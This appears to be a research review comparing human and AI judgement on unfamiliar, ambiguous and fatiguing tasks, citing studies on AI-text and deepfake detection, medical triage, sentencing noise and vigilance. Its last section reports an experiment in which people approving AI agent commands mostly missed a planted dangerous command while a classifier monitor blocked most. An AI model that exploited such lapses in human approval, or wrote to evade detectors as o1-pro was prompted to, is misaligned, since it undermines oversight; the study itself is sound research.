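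Models were usually more accurate than people on clear images, but people often did better under severe blur. When the distortion left only fine detail or reduced the contrast, people and models mostly ranked in the same order under severe distortion as under mild distortion. People's main advantage was that their accuracy varied less across types of distortion, while a model could do very well on one type and very badly on another.

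People also tended to get the same images wrong. After allowing for chance, two people's errors overlapped more than a person's and a model's did, for almost every model. A second person's answers were therefore less independent of the first person's than a model's would usually have been. The overlap between people was strongest under mild distortion, where certain images misled many people, often into the same wrong answer. Under severe distortion, people's errors differed more from one person to another.

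The scale counts a case as far from normal only if people find it hard, so a strange image that people recognise easily counts as ordinary. Researchers can use it to compare people with models at a given level of human difficulty, but it can't show that people handle unfamiliar things well in general. Recognising a blurred bicycle also uses visual skills that people practise all their lives, whereas judging a new kind of payment does not.

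### Experts and detectors on new fakes

Another approach is to test people on something they have demonstrably not seen before. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, could do this because OpenAI released a new kind of model, o1-pro, partway through their experiments. They had hired people to judge whether articles were written by humans or AI, without telling them which answers were right. Five of these people often used language models for writing and were very good at telling the articles apart. Four others, who rarely or never used the models for writing, caught 57% of AI-written articles but also flagged about half of the human-written ones, which is close to guessing. Even so, these four rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5, not far below the frequent users' 4.4.

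The table shows the share of AI-written articles that were detected when the writer was GPT-4o, a familiar model, and when it was o1-pro, which had been told to make its writing seem human.

| Detector | GPT-4o | o1-pro, made to seem human |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the five experts | 100% | 100% |
| Average expert | 93% | 74% |
| Weakest expert | 87% | 0% |
| Pangram (commercial software) | 100% | 90% |
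| GPTZero (commercial software) | 100% | 47% |
| Binoculars (open-source software) | 100% | 7% |

The majority vote was wrong about only one of the study's 300 articles. But it hides a complete failure by one expert, who relied too heavily on informal writing as a sign of a human author. Another expert's false alarm rate rose from 3% to 23%. A third, who had never used Anthropic's Claude and looked mainly for words that ChatGPT overuses, had done badly earlier on articles written by Claude. An organisation that assigned one checker to each case could have been relying on any of these three. The five-person vote worked because the experts' habits failed at different times. The result doesn't show that people have an ability that software lacks, because one program, Pangram, did nearly as well.

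People also did well in a test of deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos of people. In *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection*, Hasan, Saha and colleagues (2026) showed short silent clips to 271 people and ran ten detectors on the same clips. People's averaged ratings achieved an AUROC of 0.93, while the best detector reached 0.72. About 17 people rated each clip, and averaging removed much of the noise in one person's judgement, so this is a comparison between a crowd and each detector. The detectors dated from 2018 to 2023, and most had trained on older kinds of fake.

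The averaged ratings identified fewer than half of the newest fakes. They still ranked these fakes well (0.91) and produced no false alarms on genuine clips, so people were mainly too reluctant to call a clip fake, and a lower threshold would have caught more. People who had used AI tools made fewer mistakes than those who had never heard of them.

A narrow detector can fail when the clue it depends on changes. One deepfake detector looks for faint signs of a pulse in the skin of a face. Its developers reported an AUROC of 0.999 on face-swap videos, which partly preserve the original person's pulse. *PulseGuard* (2026) tested the same program on newer videos, in which software animates a whole talking face, and found an AUROC of 0.576. For one video generator it was 0.384, which means the program usually ranked a fake as more genuine than a real video. Poor results are common among deepfake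 detectors. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) found that fewer than half of the detectors tested exceeded an AUROC of 0.60 on fakes made with current methods, and that compressing an image could make them less accurate.

In a test on unfamiliar images, general-purpose AI models were more accurate than specialised detectors. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 600 AI-generated or edited images that had circulated online, often as evidence for a false claim, and 638 genuine photographs. Its measure, balanced accuracy, averages the share of fakes caught and the share of genuine photographs passed, so guessing gives 50%. Ten purpose-built visual detectors averaged 58%. One of them had averaged 95% on eight older collections but scored 61% on this one. Language models specialised for detecting fakes averaged 60%, and general-purpose models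 averaged 73%. The best general-purpose model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, caught 60% of the fakes and flagged under 2% of the genuine photographs.

Some of this success came from knowledge of the world. For a fake picture of the Hollywood sign on fire, the general-purpose model Kimi-K3's response included the fact that the real sign had survived the wildfire. This resembles the contextual judgement that people supposedly add. The models also used the material around an image. When Yu and colleagues cropped away the text and other surroundings from 126 of the fakes, the share that Gemini detected fell from 78% to 60%. The study shows that general-purpose models lose less accuracy than specialised ones, but it did not test people on these images, so it does not show whether general-purpose models have caught up with human experts.

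General knowledge doesn't guarantee accuracy on unfamiliar cases either. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey of research on distribution shift, concludes that language models handle mild shifts fairly well but can deteriorate abruptly under severe ones. In the study by Russell and colleagues, GPT-4o and the standard version of o1 detected at most 20% of the articles that o1-pro had made to seem human-written, even when given a written guide to the experts' methods.

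### Doctors and language models on altered and difficult cases

In a medical study, *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave ten physicians and five language models original and altered descriptions of patients. They asked whether each patient could look after themselves at home, needed to see a doctor, or needed a test or referral. On the original descriptions, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and physicians 90.5%. When the same patients described their symptoms in more emotional or colloquial language, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by ten percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 16. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, was the least accurate on the original descriptions but never lost more than four points, so here too stability did not go with accuracy.

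A change of wording might also change the medical facts, for instance by making pain sound worse, so Gourabathina and colleagues looked separately at cases in which most physicians gave the same answer before and after the change. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points on these cases and two of the other models lost 13 or more, while physicians' accuracy barely changed. But the physicians' stability is partly a result of selecting cases on which their majority answer was stable. The physicians' majority vote was also the answer key throughout, so a model that correctly disagreed with it would be marked wrong. The test is better evidence that wording can sway these models than that physicians judge patients more accurately. The models are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

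Newer systems can still fail badly on difficult cases. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven of them, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on 32 real cases, nearly all with X-rays or other images. Experienced clinicians chose each case because it contained something likely to defeat pattern matching, such as a hidden second injury or a history that conflicted with the scan. The systems passed 47 of 224 attempts, or 21%, and none passed more than eight cases. On one hip X-ray, all seven missed the same second fracture. Their wrong answers were fluent and expressed no doubt.

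These results are not directly comparable with the 83% that Microsoft's system scored on difficult journal cases, because the tasks were different. Microsoft's system could ask questions and order tests, and it received the findings as text. The *ClinEdge* systems had to read the images themselves and commit to a plan in a single reply. The way the *ClinEdge* cases were selected also guaranteed a hard test, and no physicians took it. Sharma and colleagues say that a surgical trainee should be able to handle the material, but clinicians who already know how a case turned out may underestimate how many colleagues would have missed the same fracture.

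By contrast, leading language models outscored physicians on most of 60 real cases in *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), while the weaker models built for that field rarely did. Broad training again served a model better than specialisation, although the study did not test shift.

### How much of the claim about people survives

There is good evidence that people handle unfamiliar cases better than models when the model is a narrow one that learned from older cases and the people have relevant experience, as with deepfakes and most software for detecting AI-written text. The evidence does not support a broader claim. Even in these cases, the best human results came from groups, and individual experts sometimes failed as completely as the software. People without relevant experience were close to guessing on AI-written articles and didn't realise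 it.

The claim remains largely untested against current general-purpose models. None of these studies had experts and such a model judge the same cases after a marked shift and scored both against answers that did not depend on the experts' opinions. None tested fraud analysts. A bank could run the comparison itself by giving its analysts and its model the same early payments from each new scam, mixed with legitimate ones, after investigators had confirmed which were which. The analysts would have to judge them individually, without seeing the model's scores.

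## Tests on ambiguous cases: disagreement, missing information and overconfidence

In ambiguous cases, the right answer may depend on a fact nobody has looked up, on chance, or on a standard that competent people dispute. A blurred photograph of a bicycle is hard to recognise but not ambiguous in this sense, because nobody disputes afterwards what it shows. Each kind of ambiguity calls for a different response, so a test that accepts only "safe" or "dangerous" may mark a good response as wrong.

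### Three kinds of ambiguity

Suppose that a customer of the invented bank wants to send £2,400 to a builder.

| Kind of ambiguity | Example | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | The record does not show whether the customer has met the builder | Ask her |
| Chance | The analyst has every fact she can get, and one in ten such payments proves fraudulent | Give a probability of 10% |
| Disputed standard | The builder did poor work at four times the usual price, which one analyst calls fraud and another a bad bargain | Report the disagreement and the reasons for it |

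A probability is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the cases rated at 10% turn out to be dangerous. Calibration alone isn't enough. A system that rated every payment at the bank's overall fraud rate would be calibrated, but it wouldn't help anyone choose which payments to check.

Experts seem to disagree more when facts are missing than when the medicine itself is uncertain. *HealthBench* is a collection of medical conversations in which physicians grade the AI's answers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that the physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was unclear, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Some experts who appear to differ in opinion may therefore be guessing differently about a fact that one question would settle.

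### Professionals judging identical files

A noise audit compares several professionals' answers on the same file. *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) did this with 50 federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Over six weeks, the judges received up to 30 reports on convicted defendants and chose a sentence for each. Twenty of the reports were real, with names and other identifying details changed.

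The sentences for one defendant, in a category covering extortion and racketeering, ranged from 3 years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. Twelve of the 45 judges who sentenced him chose 15 years or more, and another twelve chose 8 years or less. In 16 of the 20 real cases, the judges disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison at all. Experience on the bench did not reduce the disagreement. Very few judges were consistently harsh or lenient, so most of the variation was pattern noise, which correcting for each judge's overall severity would not remove.

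The judges may have taken less care because no real person's freedom was at stake. Partridge and Eldridge thought this had little effect, since experienced judges disagreed about as widely over familiar crimes. They excluded from the rankings any judge's reply requesting more information, although that may be the best reply to an incomplete file.

Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, interviewed federal judges across the country about 16 invented cases, each described by seven facts. Among the 208 judges they analysed, differences between the cases explained 45% of the variation in prison terms, and differences in the judges' overall severity explained 21%. Most of the remaining variation arose because judges weighed the same facts differently, especially whether the crime was robbery or fraud.

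The judges also disagreed about the purpose of a sentence. In one fraud case, 34% of the judges mainly wanted to deter the offender, 26% to deter other people and 26% to keep him from doing more harm. Much of the variation in sentences may therefore reflect disagreement about what a sentence should achieve rather than mistaken predictions. It is still unfair to a defendant if his sentence depends on which judge he gets.

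The insurance audit that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein made famous is closer to risk assessment. Kahneman recounts in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019) that about 50 underwriters, the specialists who price insurance, read realistic invented cases of financial firms seeking cover against fraud. The audit measured the gap between two underwriters' prices as a share of the average of the two, so prices of £10,000 and £17,600 would give a gap of 55%.

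That was the median gap for underwriters, as strategy+business reports, and the median for claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, was 43%. In the book's survey of 828 executives in various industries, the median answer for how much variation they expected in expert judgements was 10%. The insurer's own executives did not know they had a problem, according to an interview with Kahneman and Sibony in Contagious' *Expert Perspectives*. However, the audit could not show which prices were right, and it would have found the same gap even if all the underwriters had been charging too little.

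### How people react to unknown probabilities

In 1961, the economist Daniel Ellsberg described two choices, each between a bet with known odds and a bet with unknown odds. An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. When people can bet on either red or black for the same prize, many bet on red. When the options are "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", again for the same prize, many of the same people choose "black or yellow".

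No single estimate of the number of black balls can justify both choices. Let p be the probability of drawing black. Preferring red to black makes sense only if p is less than 1/3. The chance of "red or yellow" is 1 − p and the chance of "black or yellow" is 2/3, so preferring "black or yellow" makes sense only if p is more than 1/3. In both choices, people picked the bet whose odds they knew, a tendency called ambiguity aversion.

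Ellsberg's choices show what people prefer, not how accurately they estimate. An analyst who dislikes unknown odds might hold every payment to a new type of business because nobody knows its fraud rate. She would miss fewer frauds but raise more false alarms, and whether that was worthwhile would depend on the unknown fraud rate.

In a study of work tasks, human assessors were also more cautious than AI about some uncertain cases. Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, asked 31 experts and four small language models to rate how serious the consequences would be if an AI failed at each of 100 work activities, from 1 (a minor inefficiency) to 5 (injury or death). Gao and Huang counted an activity as ambiguous if the models' ratings differed strongly.

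| Activities | AI models | Technology experts | Risk and management experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models agreed (49) | 3.80 | 3.62 | 3.65 |
| Models differed slightly (17) | 3.31 | 3.30 | 3.45 |
| Models differed strongly (34) | 2.51 | 2.69 | 2.86 |

Gao and Huang attribute the gap of 0.35 in the bottom row to professional liability, reasoning that managers who would be held responsible for an accident rate doubtful tasks as riskier. That is plausible, but part of the gap may have a simpler cause, a habit of avoiding extreme ratings. In both the top and bottom rows, the managers' averages are closer than the models' to 3, the middle of the scale. But such a habit wouldn't explain the managers' higher rating in the middle row. The study had no record of actual failures to compare with the ratings, so we can't tell whether the higher ratings are more accurate.

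### One scene, two instructions

*GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models notice dangers that depend on the details of a situation. It pairs each of 1,512 computer-generated household scenes with two harmless-sounding instructions for a robot. In one scene with a candle, a coffee table and a curtained window, lighting the candle on the table is safe, but lighting it and putting it on the windowsill could start a fire. Experts scored each hazard from 1 to 5 for severity and for likelihood, and Lu and colleagues discarded any whose scores multiplied to less than 9, which removed many borderline cases.

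On average, the 13 models in the main comparison approved 88% of the safe instructions but flagged only 30% of the hazardous ones. They judged both instructions correctly in 24% of scenes, about as often as random guessing would. But their errors followed a pattern. In 70% of scenes, a model gave the same verdict on both instructions, usually approval. On 50 real photographs, the 16 models tested judged both instructions correctly 49% of the time on average.

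One possible explanation is that the models identify the danger and then assume that all will be well. Lu and colleagues investigated by having GPT-5.2 examine the written explanation for every wrong verdict. Of the 16,028 missed hazards:

- In 78%, the explanation did not identify the critical detail. One model approved taking a snack platter to a balcony table without considering that the table was in hot sun and the platter held meat and cheese.
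- In 19%, it identified the detail but not why it was dangerous. Another model noticed the paper napkins beside a warming tray but did not mention fire.
- In 1.3%, it described the danger, and the verdict was "safe" anyway.
- In 1.1%, it passed all of these checks.

Lu and colleagues then reread all 186 explanations that had passed every check, including a few for false alarms. In 173, the model had named the hazard but then assumed that an uncertain detail was harmless. For example, one model judging an instruction to empty a grill's drip pan noted that it could not confirm the temperature from the picture and that the grease could burn someone. It still approved the task, as long as the user made sure the grease was cool. This is clear overconfidence about a missing fact, but such cases made up less than 1% of all errors. The models mainly failed because they did not connect the instruction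 with the detail that made it dangerous.

The answer format contributed to the grill error, because the model had to say "safe" or "unsafe" and could not ask whether the grill was still hot. No people took the test, and the models tested are older than the best models of late 2026. Training can also correct much of the problem. After training on 2,418 examples, one small model judged both instructions correctly in 91% of new scenes from the same collection, up from 28% before training.

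### Whether language models ask

Language models can ask users to clarify a question, but older ones rarely did. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for different films. When asked whether such a question was ambiguous, most models correctly said so in about 60 to 80% of cases, though they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When given only the question, they nearly always answered it, and even the models that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less often. Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards helpful-looking answers more than admissions of doubt.

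*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5, on problems with up to four missing facts, which the models could request one at a time. The models detected that facts were missing but underestimated how many. On logic problems that lacked two facts, their estimates were too low about four times as often as they were too high. The models often stopped requesting facts too soon, although they could solve the logic problems when given all the necessary facts.

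Some models benefit more than others from asking the user questions. On programming tasks with details removed, *LHAW* (2026) found that letting GPT-5.2 ask questions raised its success rate by 22 percentage points to 91%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 79%. *AM-Bench* (2026) ran five models in four harnesses (the programs that give a model its tools and manage its steps) and found that the rate of requests for information varied more between harnesses than between models. An organisation can therefore influence how often its AI asks questions by changing the harness rather than the model.

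Having a model ask more questions may not be enough to improve its answers. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) detected missing information from signals inside six models and used them to decide when a model should ask a question. This did not reliably improve the final answers, mostly because the models made poor use of the replies.

### Expressed doubt and the spread of opinion

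Researchers can have trouble agreeing on how much doubt an answer expresses. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), two raters classified answers as hedged, qualified or assertive. Their agreement was 0.498 at first, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they had to reread their definitions and score the answers again.

Models also sometimes decline to commit. For most models in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), the most common disagreement with an individual person was that the model answered "hard to say" where the person had taken a side. This may be a fair answer to a disputed question, but only if models give it on questions where people actually disagree.

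To measure how well a model predicts human disagreement, researchers must compare both the variance of the answers and the share of people who give each answer, as *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) explains. If a share p of people call a case dangerous, the variance is p(1 − p). When 20% of people call a case dangerous and a model predicts 80%, both variances are 0.16, even though the model predicts the wrong majority. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites research in which language models generally struggled to predict how people would disagree.

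Models can also agree with one another on a standard that people do not share. In *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, physicians and three language models judged 44 cases on matters such as consent and confidentiality. The physicians agreed with one another about as much as the models did, scoring 0.77 and 0.73 on the same kind of agreement scale. But the models' agreement with the physicians' consensus ranged from 0 to 0.32 until the researchers adjusted the models to match it.

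### What a single correct label hides

Suppose that 60% of competent analysts would label a certain type of payment as fraud. If the answer key is the majority view, a model that always gives the majority answer scores 100% and the average analyst scores 60%. If the key comes from one randomly chosen analyst, the model scores 60% and another analyst 52% (0.6² + 0.4²). In both tests, the model looks more accurate only because its answers vary less than the analysts' do.

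Scoring only a model's verdicts can also miss how well it describes uncertainty. For *AcuityBench* (2026), one physician reviewed GPT-5.4's assessments of how urgently the patient needed care in 20 highly ambiguous cases. The physician agreed with the model's verdict in ten cases and with the middle verdict of an expert panel in only six, but rated the model's account of the uncertainty at least 4 out of 5 in all 20. One physician's opinion is limited evidence.

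Some apparent errors are caused by unclear questions. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) found that models scored higher when researchers added the missing details to unclear questions and kept the same answer key. *Accuracy of script concordance tests in fourth-year medical students* describes an alternative to a single key, in which medical schools score students by how closely their answers match those of an expert panel. Typically, the panel's most popular answer earns full marks and a less popular one earns part marks. This gives credit for a reasonable minority view, but it also rewards students for repeating any mistake the panel shares.

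None of these studies shows that people judge ambiguous risks more accurately than current AI. People's judgments often vary more, and their disagreement can be a sign that a fact is missing or a standard is in dispute. Disagreement between models can be a similar sign, since *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of models gave conflicting labels to 10 to 20% of safety cases. A bank needs at least two opinions on a payment to see either kind of disagreement.

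## Experiments on workload: attention, rare events and long sessions

An analyst who gives second opinions all day may be less accurate by the end of it. Psychologists have studied this kind of decline since the 1940s. Their experiments separate several causes that an office might group together as tiredness: people's attention can fade, they can see dangers too rarely to expect them, they can hear too many false alarms to believe the real ones, and they can have too little time to look properly.

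### Attention over a long watch

During the Second World War, British airmen watching radar screens for German submarines missed more of them as a watch went on, although they were well trained and had good reason to stay alert. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory test, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A pointer moved around a blank dial one step a second, and 12 times in 20 minutes it skipped a step. Participants had to report each skip. About one movement in 100 was therefore a signal, the same as the base rate of fraud at the invented bank.

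People missed more skips after the first half hour, and their accuracy did not recover during the session. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% after 30 minutes, then declined more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. In many later experiments, accuracy stopped falling within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of the decline came in the first 15.

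A half-hour break fully restored performance, and telling people how well they were doing also helped. Detection rose sharply when a telephone message told participants to try harder. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research, attribute the message's effect to the interruption rather than the encouragement. Warning participants to expect more signals at a certain time had no effect.

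### Three explanations for the same decline

A watcher who reports fewer signals may have become worse at recognising them, more reluctant to report them, or less likely to be looking. Signal detection theory, which psychologists began applying to this problem in the early 1960s, helps distinguish these causes.

Suppose that each payment gives an analyst an impression of risk. On her internal scale, safe payments average 0 and frauds average 2, and both scatter around their averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the averages, 2 in this case, is her sensitivity, written d′. She flags a payment when her impression exceeds a cutoff, called the criterion. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then:

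share of frauds flagged = Φ(d′ − criterion)

share of safe payments flagged = Φ(−criterion)

The table shows three changes that reduce the share of frauds she catches by the same amount.

| Analyst's state | d′ | Criterion | Frauds caught | Safe payments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the session | 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| More reluctant to flag | 2 | 1.5 | 69% | 7% |
| Worse at telling fraud from safe payments | 1.5 | 1 | 69% | 16% |
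| Not looking 18% of the time | 2 | 1 | 69% | 13% |

A bank that counted only missed frauds could not tell whether an analyst had become worse at distinguishing fraud from legitimate payments (lost sensitivity) or had started to require stronger evidence before flagging a payment (a stricter criterion). Asking the analyst to flag more payments corrects a strict criterion but does not restore lost sensitivity.

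Researchers have changed their minds about which explanation is right. Most studies in the 1960s and 1970s found a stricter criterion and little or no loss of sensitivity. According to Klein and Feltmate, a 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that sensitivity also fell in most of them. Thomson and colleagues later objected that many watchers make almost no false alarms even at the start. Their false alarms can hardly decrease, so a stricter criterion reduces only their detections, which looks like lost sensitivity.

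Thomson and colleagues tested this by asking people to spot the names of four-legged animals in a stream of words. For one group, they added names of other creatures to provoke more false alarms. When they compared only responses to the targets and these near misses, people's criterion became stricter over time but their sensitivity did not fall. In a separate large study, a reanalysis attributed an apparent loss of sensitivity to lapses. Klein and Feltmate still think it would be wrong to conclude that sensitivity never falls, and they expect several causes to operate at once.

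### Long sessions in real work

No one is harmed when a volunteer in an experiment fails to notice a skipped step. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether the same decline occurs in real work, using the mammograms of 1,069,566 women in England. Two of the 360 participating experts independently examined each woman's images.

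The share of cancers that the experts detected did not change over 200 cases read without a break of 20 minutes or more. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% at the 200th case, mainly because of fewer false alarms. The average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. The experts apparently began to require stronger signs of cancer before recalling a woman, but they had recalled so many women with minimal signs at the start that the change mostly spared healthy women.

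Easier cases at the end of a session could have produced the same pattern. In one arm of the trial, however, the second expert read each batch in the opposite order from the first, and both experts recalled fewer women as they went on. A study of 610,104 women in Norway found a small drop in correct recalls, 5% over the first 100 cases, and a 19% drop in false recalls, though the researchers could not rule out that radiologists had changed the order of difficult cases.

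The English experts chose their own pace and breaks, which Mackworth's participants could not do. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite a similar result from airport security, where screeners who could work for up to an hour and take a break when they wanted found as many simulated threats as those who stopped after 20 minutes. A half-hour limit therefore doesn't suit every job.

Errors may become more common late in a long shift. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of ten trainee radiologists who worked more than ten hours at a stretch. In the last two hours, 2% of their reports contained a major discrepancy from the final interpretation, compared with 1% earlier.

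Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, examined 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole judges. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero during a session and returned to about 65% after a food break. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied that the order of cases was not random. The boards tried to finish one prison's cases before a break, and prisoners without lawyers, who were less likely to get parole, usually came last. Danziger and colleagues answered that the effect remained after controlling for legal representation. Glöckner (2016) showed by simulation that part of the fall could arise if judges avoided starting long cases just before a break, because favourable rulings took longer. The 2011 study is therefore weak evidence that hunger or tiredness changes rulings this much. It also could not show whether the later rulings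 were less accurate, since a refusal of parole may be correct.

### When dangers are rare

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even in short sessions. In the best-known experiment, cited in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of search displays that contained a target from 50% to 1%, and the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%.

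*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons of this kind from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people adopted a much stricter criterion for reporting one, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The shift in criterion was not significantly smaller for professionals than for novices. It was larger when participants were told after every trial whether they had been right, probably because they learned from a long run of correct "nothing there" answers how rare the targets were. An analyst who seldom hears what happened to her payments may therefore be affected less. Smaller studies reported more extreme shifts, a possible sign of publication bias, so the true average shift may be smaller than the estimate.

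A stricter criterion is partly a sensible response to rarity. With base rate b, the cheapest policy is to flag a case when the evidence is more likely to come from a dangerous case than from a safe one by at least this factor:

required factor = ((1 − b) / b) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If the two errors are equally bad, the factor is 1 at a base rate of 50% and 99 at a base rate of 1%. In the bell-curve model, suppose a searcher at a base rate of 50% misses 7% of targets and gives false alarms on 7% of searches without a target. To make as few errors as possible at a base rate of 1%, the searcher should miss 53% of targets. The participants in Wolfe's experiment missed fewer than that. Their behaviour becomes dangerous when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the factor at a base rate of 1% returns to 1, and the searcher should miss only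 7% of targets.

Results from an airport-screening game suggest that the rarity of each type of target affects detection, as well as the overall rate of targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those appearing less than 0.15% of the time. Players also had less practice with the rarest items, so the effects of rarity and unfamiliarity are hard to separate. A bank would have the same difficulty with the first cases of a new scam.

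*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies that have failed to eliminate the effect: showing searchers which areas they had not yet looked at, splitting the display in two and imposing a delay before answering. Having two people search gave mixed results.

Planting extra targets works better. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to search for a T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Adding 50 displays with feedback improved detection in the ordinary displays without raising false alarms, whether all or half of the added displays contained a T. But when people searched for both T and O, the benefit depended on how often each letter appeared in the added displays.

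Airports do something similar by projecting fake weapons into X-ray images of bags. A bank could insert known frauds into its analysts' queue, which should help them catch more frauds of the same kinds. The T and O experiment gives less reason to expect this to help with new frauds that look different.

### Alarms that are usually false

An analyst who works from alerts sees many more suspicious cases than one who reads every payment, but most of the alerts are false. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers often accept false alerts because they set the threshold low to avoid missing anything critical. *Cry Wolf* (2020) notes that systems for detecting intruders on computer networks often have false alarm rates above 95%.

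*Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) tested how people respond to alarms that are sometimes false. About 90% of participants responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be real. The other 10% responded to all alarms or none.

Matching of this kind could lead the invented bank to miss most of the frauds its detector flags. Of its 585 daily alerts, 90 are real, or about 15%. If analysts investigated a random 15% of the alerts, they would find about 14 of the 90 frauds and miss 76. This is close to a worst case, because analysts who read the alerts before choosing would do better. Still, a detector that catches 90% of frauds may protect far fewer customers than that figure suggests if analysts investigate only some of its alerts.

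Evidence is mixed on how much false alarms reduce people's responses to warnings. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that participants ignored warnings of road hazards whether or not the warnings were highly reliable. It cites simulator studies in which drivers complied less with systems prone to false alarms, and others in which compliance was similar. But drivers can also look at the road, and an alarm's past reliability may matter more to someone with no other source of information.

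### Time pressure

The invented bank needs 33 analysts to give each alert 20 minutes. With only 20 analysts, it could give each alert about 12 minutes, so they would have to skip part of the review, perhaps the phone call that reveals the builder in the kitchen.

Laboratory searches show that people can miss targets by deciding too soon that nothing is there. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, students took an average of 2.8 seconds to report correctly that a display had no target. In the sessions with planted displays, they took 3.0 seconds and also found more targets. People sometimes also answer too quickly and then realise their mistake, which they can correct if the task lets them go back.

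There is less evidence that imposed deadlines worsen performance. Caruso and colleagues found that time limits of under six seconds did not significantly change the effect of rarity on either criterion or sensitivity. But they compared separate experiments, and those with tight limits may also have used simpler displays. The comparison also covers only the extra effect of rarity, which could stay the same even if a deadline increased misses equally for rare and common targets.

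*Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of 2.9 million examinations in which major discrepancies rose with the volume of work and the length of shifts. The busiest shifts may also have had more difficult cases, so volume may not account for the whole association. Speed alone is not always harmful, since the mammography experts who chose their own pace worked about 25% faster by the 200th case and detected cancers at the same rate.

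### One dangerous command among routine requests

Many people now supervise AI agents, work that combines rare dangers, frequent false alarms and long sessions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user to approve each command before running it. In "auto mode", a language model used as a classifier instead checks the commands and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment comparing the two methods.

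Anthropic used a research vendor to hire 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic then ran the classifier on the same commands.

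The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The fall in blocking is proportionally large, but fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. Even if people had kept blocking 17% of dangerous commands throughout, they would have approved about five in six. The size of the fall is also uncertain, because careless testers may have clicked through more prompts and so met the command later, which would account for some of the fall.

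Most of the failure probably comes from what people learn to expect of these prompts. In ordinary use, Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run individual commands, so each prompt resembles an alarm that is nearly always false. They reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, which suggests that the form of a request affects how closely people look at it. However, a plan also gives people more to disagree with, and they may reject a safe plan because they want a different design.

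Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people blocked six that the classifier allowed. Together with the totals, these figures show exactly how the two sets of decisions overlap.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

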